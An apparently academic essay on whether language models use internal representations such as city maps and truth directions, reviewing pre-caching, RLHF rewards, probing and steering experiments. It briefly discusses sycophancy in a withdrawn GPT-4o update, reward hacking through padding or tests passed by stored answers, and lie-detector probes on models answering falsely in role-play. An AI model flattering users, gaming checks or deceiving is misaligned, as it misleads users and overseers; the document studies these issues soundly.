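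A test that measures only the loss on the next token can miss uses of a representation later in the text. Suppose a researcher erases latitude from the activation at "Oslo" in the sentence "The June nights in Oslo, the capital of Norway, are short." The next token is a comma, and latitude doesn't help predict it, so the loss on that token stays the same. But the model might need the latitude to predict "short", six words later.

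Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways a model's earlier activations could come to help with later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help later, even though it doesn't help with the current prediction. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes something for the current prediction that is also useful later. To separate the two, they train some models "myopically", by blocking the signal from later losses to earlier activations. These models can still read earlier activations, but training doesn't reward an activation for helping with later tokens.

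They first built a task in which preparing should help. The model receives one random number x at a time and usually has to output that number. With probability p, it must instead output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number never helps with the current output. But a small two-layer model can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it does better if it computes each sine when its number arrives.

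With p at 0.01, each sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The normally trained model computed the sines anyway, and linear probes could read them after the first layer. Its loss, divided by p, was 0.096. The myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. So the ordinary training objective can produce features that are useless for the next output.

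Pre-caching mattered much less in a small language model. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2 from scratch on web text:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| normal training | 3.28 |
| myopic training | 3.40 |
| no information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept all but 0.12 of that reduction. Most of what this model carried forward was therefore probably useful for the current token too. In another version, a separate frozen model supplied the earlier activations, so the network only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that the normal model loses very little accuracy on the current token by preparing for later ones.

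Despite the small gap, next-token tests will underestimate how much a model uses a breadcrumb, because they don't measure how it helps with later tokens. Pre-caching also became more important in larger models, up to the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. In those experiments, Wu and colleagues started from normally pretrained models, so some pre-cached features may have survived the myopic training. They also used sequences of only 64 tokens, which can't reveal preparation over longer distances.

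Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third possibility. A transformer applies the same weights at every position. If training develops a feature because it helps at one position, the model may compute it at other positions where it doesn't help. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. They split the training signal for a feature at a given position into three parts:

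- **Direct:** the signal from the next token, through the feature.
- **Pre-cached:** the signal from later tokens, through the feature.
- **Shared:** the signal from all paths that don't pass through the activation at that layer and position.

They trained a model on Othello and compared squares that affected which moves were legal next with squares that didn't. They then estimated how much each part of the signal had pushed the model towards representing these squares. These are the 95% confidence intervals, where a positive number means a push towards the feature:

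| Signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the interval for the direct signal includes zero, but the other two intervals are positive. So some of the board representation seems to develop because it helps with later moves, and some because the same weights compute it elsewhere. Rofin and colleagues think this may explain why other researchers found the board representation fragile, especially when different boards allow the same next moves.

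If training produced a feature through pre-caching, erasing it should damage later predictions, even if the next-token prediction doesn't change. If the feature is there only because of circuit sharing, a probe may read it at a position where nothing depends on it. To distinguish these cases, a test has to measure the loss over the rest of the text, not only on the next token.

How far ahead to measure depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares how much a model's activations reveal about tokens it will produce later. On text from a formal grammar, this information faded steadily with distance, but on another task it stayed comparatively high. These results can help a researcher choose which later tokens to check, but they don't show whether the model uses the information.

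The success measure for a pretrained model does not include truth, because the losses on later tokens, like the loss on the next token, compare predictions with text. Success for a tuned model also depends on more than the next token, because in RLHF the reward model scores the complete answer.

### Approval and truth

In RLHF, raters affect the model only through which answer they prefer. If they prefer a false answer because they believe it, training rewards it as much as if it were true. Suppose the raters in the Kraków case haven't heard about the move, and 90% of them prefer "Warsaw". In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for "Warsaw" is then higher by ln 9, or about 2.2 points. An edit that makes the tuned model answer "Kraków" would make its answer true but lower its reward.

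Williams could use the frog to defend truth as the standard. Frogs snap at black specks because many of those specks are flies. Similarly, raters reward answers they believe, and they may believe many of those answers because they are true. The comparison is imperfect because a frog that catches dirt gets no food, while a model that gives a convincing false answer gets the full reward. Approval affects the model's training much as food affects the frog's survival, and truth matters only as far as it affects approval.

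The difference between approval and truth matters in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal. A structure that tracked the user's beliefs could help explain why such a model succeeded by the standard of its training, even where that structure made the answers less true.

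Truth can still be part of the standard where raters can check it. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that tuning gives a model the function of being accurate in domains where raters emphasised accuracy. They add that a model with this function can still often be wrong, just as an animal's predator detector can have many false alarms. This seems right, but it means that a researcher needs to know what the raters checked. Truth is a reasonable measure for a question about the capital of Poland if raters looked up the answer, but it is a poor guide to what training rewarded on a medical question that few of them could answer.

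The reward model adds another gap because it only approximates what raters want. If raters mostly preferred longer answers because those contained more correct details, the reward model might learn to reward length. The language model could then earn a higher score by adding padding that no rater wanted, and training would use that score to update its weights.

Williams's position may be inconsistent. It excludes truth from the pretraining standard because the loss is computed only from the text. But the RLHF training algorithm uses only the reward model's score, which depends on truth through the raters, just as pretraining text depends on truth through its writers. In both cases, when the text or ratings conflict with the facts, the training signal matches the text or ratings.

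Truth probably has a more direct influence in RLHF than in pretraining, because raters judge the model's own answers and may have instructions to check them, while writers of ordinary text have many other aims, such as creating fiction or persuading people. The difference is one of degree and varies with the topic and the raters.

Even accurate raters don't make truth the only thing that RLHF rewards. The training objective also penalises the tuned model for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the raters have heard the news and 90% prefer "Kraków", which gives it a lead of 2.2 points, while the starting model still gives "Warsaw" 95%:

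| β | Probability of "Kraków" under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 81% |

With β at 1, a model that maximises the objective would still give the false answer about two-thirds of the time. Williams might reply that the penalty only limits how far training can go, while the reward reinforces particular answers. That is a sensible way to identify the task, but it differs from defining success by the training objective, which would also count closeness to the pretrained model as part of success.

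### Whether tuning is too marginal to matter

Grindrod objects to giving RLHF such an important role. He calls it "a relatively marginal procedure", because pretraining is responsible for most of what makes language models impressive. Large pretrained models could already hold useful conversations, and GPT-3 outperformed some earlier fine-tuned models without any fine-tuning of its own. He thinks it would be odd if a small later adjustment determined whether a model's states represent the world at all.

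*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) raises a related doubt. It holds that techniques like RLHF mainly control a model's outputs and leave its internal representations largely unchanged. The paper states this as a belief, not an experimental result, but the claim suggests a problem for Williams. If a model developed a map of Europe during pretraining and tuning didn't change it, it isn't obvious why we should judge the map by a different standard after tuning.

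Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the standard for judging a model's states is separate from the model's abilities. Simple animals have states that represent their surroundings, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without any such states. Even if tuning adds little to what a model can do, it can introduce a requirement that the model's answers fit the facts.

This answers Grindrod's general objection, because a small cause can change what counts as success. But it doesn't show that the new standard applies to every structure in the tuned model. RLHF might preserve the map because the map helps the model give answers raters prefer. It might instead leave the map alone because the map never affected the reward, or because the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged any change. Tuning helps explain why the map is still there only in the first case.

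To find out which case applies, a researcher could edit the map and measure the reward on the kinds of prompts used in tuning. If the reward doesn't change, there is little reason to think tuning gave the map a new function. Comparing the map before and after tuning would also help, though the map can stay the same because it already worked well.

Calling tuning marginal is also less accurate for current models than it was for earlier ones. DeepSeek's R1, for example, went through large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This kind of training may explain much of what such models can do, but it also adds a standard of success that doesn't depend on raters, which is whether the answer is correct.

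### When an automatic check decides

For a model tuned with verifiable rewards, an answer succeeds if it passes a test. A researcher can then score an intervention with the same test used in training. When a mathematical problem has one correct answer, this comes close to scoring whether the answer is true, regardless of how convincing it sounds.

But a model can pass the test without being correct. For example, if the check for a sorting program uses only three lists, a program that stores those lists in sorted order passes without being able to sort anything else. Training would reward that program as much as one that can sort any list, so a structure that helps the model guess what the test contains would contribute to its success. The same problem would arise if Poland moved its capital and the test still used the old answer key, because the model would have to answer "Warsaw" to pass.

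A check of the final answer also doesn't cover the steps that led to it, so a model that makes two errors that cancel out gets the full reward. If an intervention corrects one of these errors in an intermediate value, the other error makes the final answer wrong. The correction lowers the model's test score, even though it makes the intermediate step more accurate. Williams's reasoning favours judging the model by the test, because only the final answer affected the reward.

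Under reinforcement learning, the standard for success can still be predicting text rather than stating the truth. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the model reasons about how a passage will continue, and the reward depends on the segment that actually follows, so the method needs no human ratings. *RLP* (2025) also adds a reward during pretraining, for reasoning before predicting ordinary text, and needs no separate verifier. If most of the text still names Warsaw, both methods should favour "Warsaw", as ordinary pretraining does.

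So a researcher needs to know the source of the reward as well as the training method. For a model like R1, the source also varies between prompts, because its last training stage combined automatic checks with reward models. The same internal structure might help the model pass an automatic check on a math problem but lower its score from a reward model on an open-ended question. A researcher would have to report these results separately, since averaging them could make the structure appear to have no effect on success.

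## Testing whether a model relies on facts about the world or on word statistics

Suppose a researcher finds a map of cities in a model's activations and shows that later layers respond to it. Writers tend to mention nearby cities together, so a structure that matches the real map also roughly matches how place names occur together in text. The model might rely on the match to the text, and the match to the real map might be a side effect.

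In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on facts about the world or on word statistics. The experiment needs cases where the text and the world disagree, which can be hard to find because text reflects geography so closely.

### How closely text follows the map

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would by chance. Suppose "Oslo" and "Bergen" each appear in 1% of passages. If the names were unrelated, 0.01% of passages would contain both. If 0.05% do, the names occur together five times as often as they would by chance.

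Karkada and colleagues assume that, for place names, this ratio depends only on the distance between the places. They study simple word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based only on such ratios. They prove that, for an idealised grid of places, a linear probe can read approximate coordinates from these lists. The 48 contiguous US states don't lie on a grid, but the patterns predicted for them from distance alone still looked similar to those in real word embeddings and in a large language model. So counts of word pairs alone can produce a map-like structure.

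When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia statistics, the resulting embeddings still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order. Other seasonal words provided enough information, because a word like "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". The researchers expect geography to work similarly. If so, co-occurrence counts could indicate how far apart two cities are even if no passage mentions both.

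Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's world map such statistics can reproduce. He trained the same kind of probe on the same places, but replaced the model's activations with fixed vectors based on which words occur together:

| What the probe reads | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| average of the vectors for the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
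| one vector for the place's Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2-7B's activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Llama-2 clearly does better than the Wikipedia vectors, even though those vectors already identify the right place. But most of the probe's accuracy comes from information about the country. Giving every place the average coordinates of its country produces an R² of about 0.96. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, the R² fell to 0.01 or less, although a new probe could still partly order the places within each country.

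Text contains many clues to a place's country or region. For example, the word vectors for places further east tend to be closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", and the vectors for places further west tend to be closer to those for American universities such as "ucla". These patterns don't show that Llama-2 answers questions from word statistics, and Barenholtz leaves causal tests to others.

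### Tightening each match separately

Williams suggests changing a model's activations to match the real world more closely, separately changing them to match the text more closely, and comparing how much each change improves the model's success. If the model uses the real relation between countries and capitals, tightening the match to real capitals should help more at some layer than tightening the match to the text. Loosening the match to real capitals should also do more harm.

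We can test whether a model relies on facts about the world or on word statistics only where the two differ. For example, Williams expects "Australia" to occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with its capital, "Abuja".

We can work through the Australian case with invented numbers. Suppose that in some context, such as casual online comments, people follow "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time. The model starts by giving each a probability of 50%. Tightening the match to real capitals raises "Canberra" to 90%, and tightening the match to the text lowers it to 40%:

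| Edit | Probability of the true answer | Expected loss on what people write |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| towards real capitals | 0.9 | 1.424 |
| towards the text | 0.4 | 0.673 |

The loss after the first edit is −(0.6 × ln 0.1 + 0.4 × ln 0.9), or 1.424. On Williams's view, a pretrained model succeeds by predicting text, and a tuned model succeeds partly by giving true answers. So the edit towards the text is better for the pretrained model, and the edit towards real capitals is better for the tuned one.

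One context isn't enough to decide, though, so the researcher has to average the loss over the range of contexts in which the model does its task. Suppose that people write "Canberra" 95% of the time in encyclopedias, and the two edits have the same effects on the model's probabilities as before. The edit towards real capitals now lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.215, and the other edit raises it to 0.896. If three quarters of the relevant contexts are like encyclopedias and one quarter are like casual comments, the average loss is 0.517 after the first edit and 0.840 after the second. A closer match to real capitals then improves even a pretrained model.

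The researcher also has to choose the rival structure carefully. If the second edit used the exact percentages for each context, it would always have the lowest expected loss, whatever the model relied on, because no prediction can do better than the text's own frequencies. A fairer rival is a fixed structure, such as a table of how often each country's name occurs near each city's. Williams has something similar in mind, since he doesn't suggest that models store the frequency of every sequence in their training data.

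Edits near the output have a similar problem. Pushing the final activation towards the words that people write lowers the loss trivially, just as pushing it towards "banana" makes a model output "banana". The experiment is more informative in the middle of the model, where later layers still have to use the edited structure. The two edits should also change the activations by the same amount, or the larger one might lower the loss more only because of its size.

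Middle layers also matter because a pretrained model may use true geography to predict false sentences, as with the writer with poor geography in the last section. Suppose a character in a story always swaps the capitals of Hungary and Romania. To predict that this character will call Budapest the capital of Romania, a model could first retrieve the real capitals and then swap them. Tightening the match to real capitals in the layer that retrieves them would then lower the loss on the false sentence, while the same edit after the swap would raise it. The researcher would therefore have to test several layers to see whether the edit lowers the loss at any of them.

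### Moving cities towards and away from their true locations

*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) studied DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, two pretrained models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, using cities from 100 countries. Distances between countries in the models' activations correlated only weakly with real distances, at about 0.2 on average. But linear probes could predict the approximate locations of cities, and nonlinear probes did better.

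They then used the probes to edit the activations in small repeated steps, much as Li and colleagues had edited the Othello model's representation of the board. Each step moved the probe's predicted coordinates closer to the city's true ones, or further away if the step was reversed.

Their first test measured how editing the model's activations affected a separate classifier trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Moving the activations towards the true coordinates raised the classifier's accuracy, moving them away lowered it, and adding random noise made no difference. They also edited GPT-Neo's activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not enough to change its answer.

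The second test measured GPT-Neo's own next-word predictions. The prompt gave the name of a city and its administrative district, followed by "is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues edited the activation at the last token of the city's name in layer 12, using 80 steps:

| Measure | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| top word is the correct country | +0.18 points | −49.59 points |
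| correct country is in the top five | +0.35 points | −69.84 points |
| logit of the correct country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

The improvements were tiny but statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do, so better coordinates didn't help much. But moving the activations away reduced accuracy almost to zero, so accuracy must have started at about 50%. If GPT-Neo named countries by using this location, correcting the location should have fixed more of the wrong answers, unless most of them had other causes. For instance, the model might have continued some prompts with "the" instead of a country's name.

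The editing method probably explains part of the asymmetry. Moving towards the true location stops having much effect once the probe's error is close to zero, but moving away from it has no such limit. Suppose a linear probe starts 5 degrees off and each step changes the error by a tenth. After 80 steps, the error is about 0.001 degrees if the steps go towards the true location, and over 10,000 degrees, far outside the range of real coordinates, if they go away from it. Activations that far from normal might ruin many kinds of answers, and Chen and colleagues report no random control for next-word prediction, so the large drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The small improvement is better evidence that the model responds to this information, because general damage probably wouldn't make the answers more accurate.

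### Two criticisms of the experiment

Williams argues that because both models were only pretrained, the researchers should have scored the models' answers by their probability in text, not their truth. Williams also objects that the researchers tested only the match to real locations and didn't compare it with a match to word statistics.

The abstract of *More than Correlation* reports an effect on next-word prediction, but this doesn't answer the first criticism. GPT-Neo was predicting the next word, as it was trained to do, but Chen and colleagues judged it by a different standard from the one used in training. They scored the predicted words against each city's true country, and the logit they measured was also the true country's.

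This probably made little difference to the results, since people usually get the country right when they write it after a city's name. A researcher could easily rescore the experiment by measuring the loss on real sentences about the same cities. The choice would matter much more for capitals, because "Sydney" might be a more common answer for Australia than the correct one, "Canberra".

The second criticism is more serious. Moving Tokyo's activation towards the city's true coordinates probably also moves it towards the activations of other Japanese cities, which appear in similar texts. In the models Barenholtz tested, almost all of the probe's accuracy came from information about the country, which is also what Chen and colleagues asked for. If the same is true of GPT-Neo, their edit may have strengthened or weakened a marker for the country, and the model may never have used latitude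 or longitude.

The Tokyo edit has the same weakness. Brazil's score may have risen along with Argentina's because the two countries are neighbours, or because people often write about them together.

London, Ontario, one of the cities in their data, could help to separate the two explanations. It is in Canada, but the name "London" occurs mostly in texts about Britain, so a structure based on the city's real location would place it in North America, while one based on the name's associations would place it in Europe. Including the word "Ontario" in the prompt would reveal the location, so a researcher would need to indicate which London is meant less directly.

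### Later experiments on space

Later work has added better evidence that models respond to spatial directions, but it has not added a comparison with word statistics. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied the positions of objects instead of cities. They gave an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and found directions in its activations for six spatial relations. The direction for "diagonally above and to the right" was close to the sum of those for "above" and "right", at least after they reduced the activations to the few dimensions that mattered most for these relations.

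They then added one of these directions just before the model answered a question about where an object was. An intervention counted as a success if the model named the relation they had added:

| Relation added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| above | 100 |
| below | 100 |
| left | 100 |
| right | 79 |
| in front | 62 |
| behind | 5 |

The overall success rate was 74.3%. Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses a spatial representation, but the same results could occur if the "above" direction simply made the word "above" more likely. They intervened at the last position before the answer, where directly raising a word's probability is most likely to work.

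To separate these explanations, a researcher could add the direction for "the cup is above the table" and then ask where the table is relative to the cup. The model should answer "below" if it uses the direction as a position, but "above" if the direction only makes that word more likely. An answer of "below" wouldn't entirely rule out word statistics, because a model could learn from text that "above" and "below" swap when the objects do.

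In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared several geometric structures that might describe how models represent cities. Their method takes the distances between cities that each structure implies, looks for a linear map that reproduces them from the activations, and measures the error on held-out examples. In all three models they tested, distances on a sphere fitted the activations better than distances on the flat or cylindrical maps they tried. But all the structures were based on the cities' true coordinates. A researcher could add distances calculated from word statistics to the same comparison. This would show which structure the activations match best, but not which one the model uses.

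Their interventions involved dates and times instead of cities. Adding noise to as few as two of the dimensions they had found made the model's answers worse, while adding it to small random sets of dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses information in those dimensions. But the noise disrupts both how well that information matches the calendar and how well it matches patterns in the text, so the test can't show which of the two the model relies on.

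Decoding a more accurate map from a model's representations doesn't show that the model uses the map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a linear readout that predicts the coordinates of held-out street intersections in Manhattan with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained model. The paper states that it doesn't show the model using this structure. Its evidence that the model uses spatial information comes from a separate feature, called a goal compass.

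The world and the statistics are easier to separate in an artificial setting. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers to predict the moves of a random walker on a grid that had to reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. In one version, obstacles made the probabilities for the next move identical at three different squares. The activations after the first attention step still reflected the walker's position, and later layers converted this into predictions about the next move.

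But the researchers didn't edit the model's representation of the walker's position to test whether the model used it. In their one-layer models, knowing which of the three squares the walker was on can't have helped. No later token position reads the activation after that attention step, so it affects only the prediction of the next move, which should be the same for all three squares. This is probably a case of the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues describe.

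Researchers can also change the training text. *Rewriting History* (2025) edited training documents to add or remove co-occurrences of the two names in a fact, then retrained the model. Adding co-occurrences made the model more likely to learn the fact, though it still didn't learn all of the targeted facts. A similar experiment could make Sydney and Australia occur together more often, without changing any statement about the capital, and check whether the model's internal structure changes. This would show where the structure comes from, but not whether it helps because it matches the text or because it matches the world, since a model can learn real geography from text too.

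As of December 2026, no published study appears to have made the full comparison that Williams proposes, although the tools for it exist. A researcher could choose places whose names suggest the wrong location, as Barenholtz recommends, and use other places to learn to predict activations separately from a place's coordinates and from its word vector. The researcher would then move each chosen place's activation the same distance towards one prediction or the other, with random moves as a control, and measure the loss on text and whether the answers are true.

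The main difficulty would be that the two predictions are so similar. When Barenholtz removed the part of Llama-2's activations that word vectors could predict, the probe's R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Word statistics therefore predict most of what a linear probe reads as location, and the experiment would have to detect the effect of the small part they don't predict.

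## Testing whether a representation of truth guides what a model says

A representation of truth is harder to test than one of latitude because a model could use an accurate record of what is true to write something false. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a truth-telling model and a deceiving one would both do better with more accurate beliefs, but would write very different things. So if a researcher edits a model's record of what is true, no single change in the output would show that the model uses it.

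They compare this with testing for grammatical number. A model should predict "are" after "People", and if a researcher edits the activation at "People" from plural to singular, the model should give "is" a higher probability than "are". The researcher knows which change in the output to look for before running the experiment.

In one thought experiment about truth, someone leaving the house in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model should recommend the umbrella. Suppose a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model recommends the newspaper instead. This is some evidence that the model used the activation's information about truth. But if the prompt had asked for bad advice, the same edit might have made the model recommend the umbrella.

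### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that an internal representation has to meet to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** a probe or other decoder gets the right truth values from it, on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the truth values are logically consistent, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change them.
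- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works across different subjects, such as cities and plants.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to work out its output.

Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe tracks truth, because researchers can test it only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that tracked any of these properties would get the same score. Disputed claims about economics might separate truth from the other properties, but researchers have no agreed labels for such claims.

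Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent record would not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. However, a record of what most Westerners believe, or of what is true in an imaginary world, could also be fairly coherent.

Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, because without it researchers couldn't decode a model's beliefs about subjects that the probe wasn't trained on. It also doesn't distinguish truth from other properties, since a measure of how probable a sentence is, for example, might work the same way for every subject.

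Showing that a model uses a representation isn't enough to show that it represents truth. The representation must also meet the other three criteria. For example, erasing the information about which noun is the subject of a sentence would probably make a model worse at judging facts, but that information isn't a record of what is true.

### Probes that failed on negated sentences

These requirements respond partly to an earlier failure. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed to read a model's beliefs. They ran short true and false statements through Meta's LLaMA 30b, trained neural-network probes on several subjects, and tested them on a subject they had left out. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the results for scientific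 facts, across three late layers:

| Test statements | Probe's training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original facts | other subjects | 81–83% |
| negated facts | other subjects | 37–41% |
| negated facts | all subjects, including the original facts, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 17–19%, because it would have misclassified the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The probes therefore responded to negation a little, but they mostly detected something other than truth. This may have been what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", which is high for "earth" and "sun" whether or not the sentence contains "not".

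Later probes overcame this failure. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) reached 94% accuracy at distinguishing simple true statements from false ones. A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes misclassified nearly all negated statements, and they recovered only in the middle layers. A model may therefore work out whether a whole sentence is true several layers after a probe can separate simple true and false statements. This delay can't explain the earlier failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of the model.

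### Moving activations along a truth direction

A probe that handles negation still doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2 models use it. They first swapped activations between prompts that asked the model to label a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". The prompts differed only in whether the statement placed Chicago or Toronto in Canada. Some of the swaps that affected the answer were on the statement's last word and full stop, so Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction there.

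One of their methods subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They added the resulting direction to false statements and subtracted it from true ones, to see whether the model's labels would change. They tested this on statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", while the directions came from other material, such as sentences about cities.They scored each push like a swap in activation patching, by the share of a gap that it closed. Here the gap is between true and false statements, in the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". An effect of 1 would mean that the model labels false statements as true with as much confidence as it labels genuinely true ones. These are some of the results:

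| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| city statements and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| same statements, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| probable and improbable text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

This is strong evidence that later layers respond to the first direction when the model judges statements. That direction came from sentences on another subject that the model wasn't asked to label, so it probably doesn't just force the word "TRUE". The logistic regression probe classified the Spanish statements about as accurately, but its direction had much less effect in the smaller model.

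The third direction tests whether probability, rather than truth, could explain the effect. It comes from text that is neither true nor false and varies only in how probable its last word is. In the Spanish statements, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, so making a statement look more probable might have the same effect as making it look true.

The city statements help to separate truth from probability. The two had a correlation of 0.85 for the ordinary statements but −0.63 for the negated ones, because "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". Using both groups to find a direction should therefore remove much of the influence of probability, and this direction had a larger effect than the one found from probable text. A clearer test would be to push negated Spanish statements, for which the correlation was −0.89, because the truth and probability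 directions should usually move their labels in opposite ways.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they used only uncontroversial statements, so they can't tell truth from what people commonly believe.

### Beyond true-or-false questions

These experiments asked the model to judge a statement, so they show at most that it uses the direction for that task. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) later confirmed that such judgments are easy to change. At the best layer and strength, steering along similar directions switched the label in almost all cases for every model family tested except Qwen.

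Researchers can also remove the direction, which is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a test in which removing the direction should change the model's answer to true statements from "Yes" to "No". But a model that has lost the information might also answer "Yes" to everything, so it would be better to check whether true and false statements now get the same answers.

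*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how widely truth directions apply by training probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But such probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user or when the prompt asked it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, so a general direction does exist.

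They then steered Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions that were not in true-or-false form. For each question, they measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of data raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, making the ratio about 5% larger. Steering along the general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07, making the ratio about 7% smaller. When the model initially favoured the wrong answer, steering had almost no effect.

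This is only weak evidence that truth directions influence open answers, and the general direction, which was best for detection, had the wrong effect. One possible reason is that an open question doesn't yet contain a statement to mark as true, so it isn't clear what pushing the model towards "true" should do. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction mixes facts with the tendency to agree with users.

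Models that continue text provide better evidence. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that pretraining encourages models to represent whether statements are true, because false statements tend to occur together. If a model can tell that an author's first claim is false, it can better predict that the next one will be false too.

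Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of two statements that were either both correct or both random. In one experiment, 99% of the sequences were correct, so knowing which kind a sequence was could improve predictions of the second statement by at most about 0.08 bits on average. The model memorised the correct statements within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could tell true sequences from false ones. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the correct second statement a lower probability if the first was false. This suggests that the model was using a representation of truth to predict false statements, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

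They also tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about which languages people speak. The correct next word was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. When they added a truth direction at every position in layer 11, the correct word tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. We'd expect this if the model uses the truth of earlier sentences to predict the next word. But they also added the direction in the sentence the model was completing, which might have made the correct word more probable directly. A researcher could separate these explanations by adding the direction only in the earlier sentences.

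### Correct information behind wrong answers

Several studies have found correct information in the activations of models that give wrong answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. It kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants and incorrectly in character. It then placed both answers after the same role-play instruction, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the instruction.

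Many earlier probes did badly on this test, apparently because they had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. A further test suggests this explanation. The researchers asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with an incorrect one in the right format, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception gave reversed readings on some other tests. A new probe, whose training data included instructions to give wrong answers, separated true and false answers in the role-play test with an AUROC of 0.976 in Llama 3.3 70B.

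The activations therefore still distinguish true from false answers while the model plays a character. But the new probe reads an activation at the end of the answer, which can't have influenced the words before it. The model might represent an answer as false only once the answer is in its context. To show that the model had the correct information in time to use it, a researcher would have to probe and edit activations before the answer begins.

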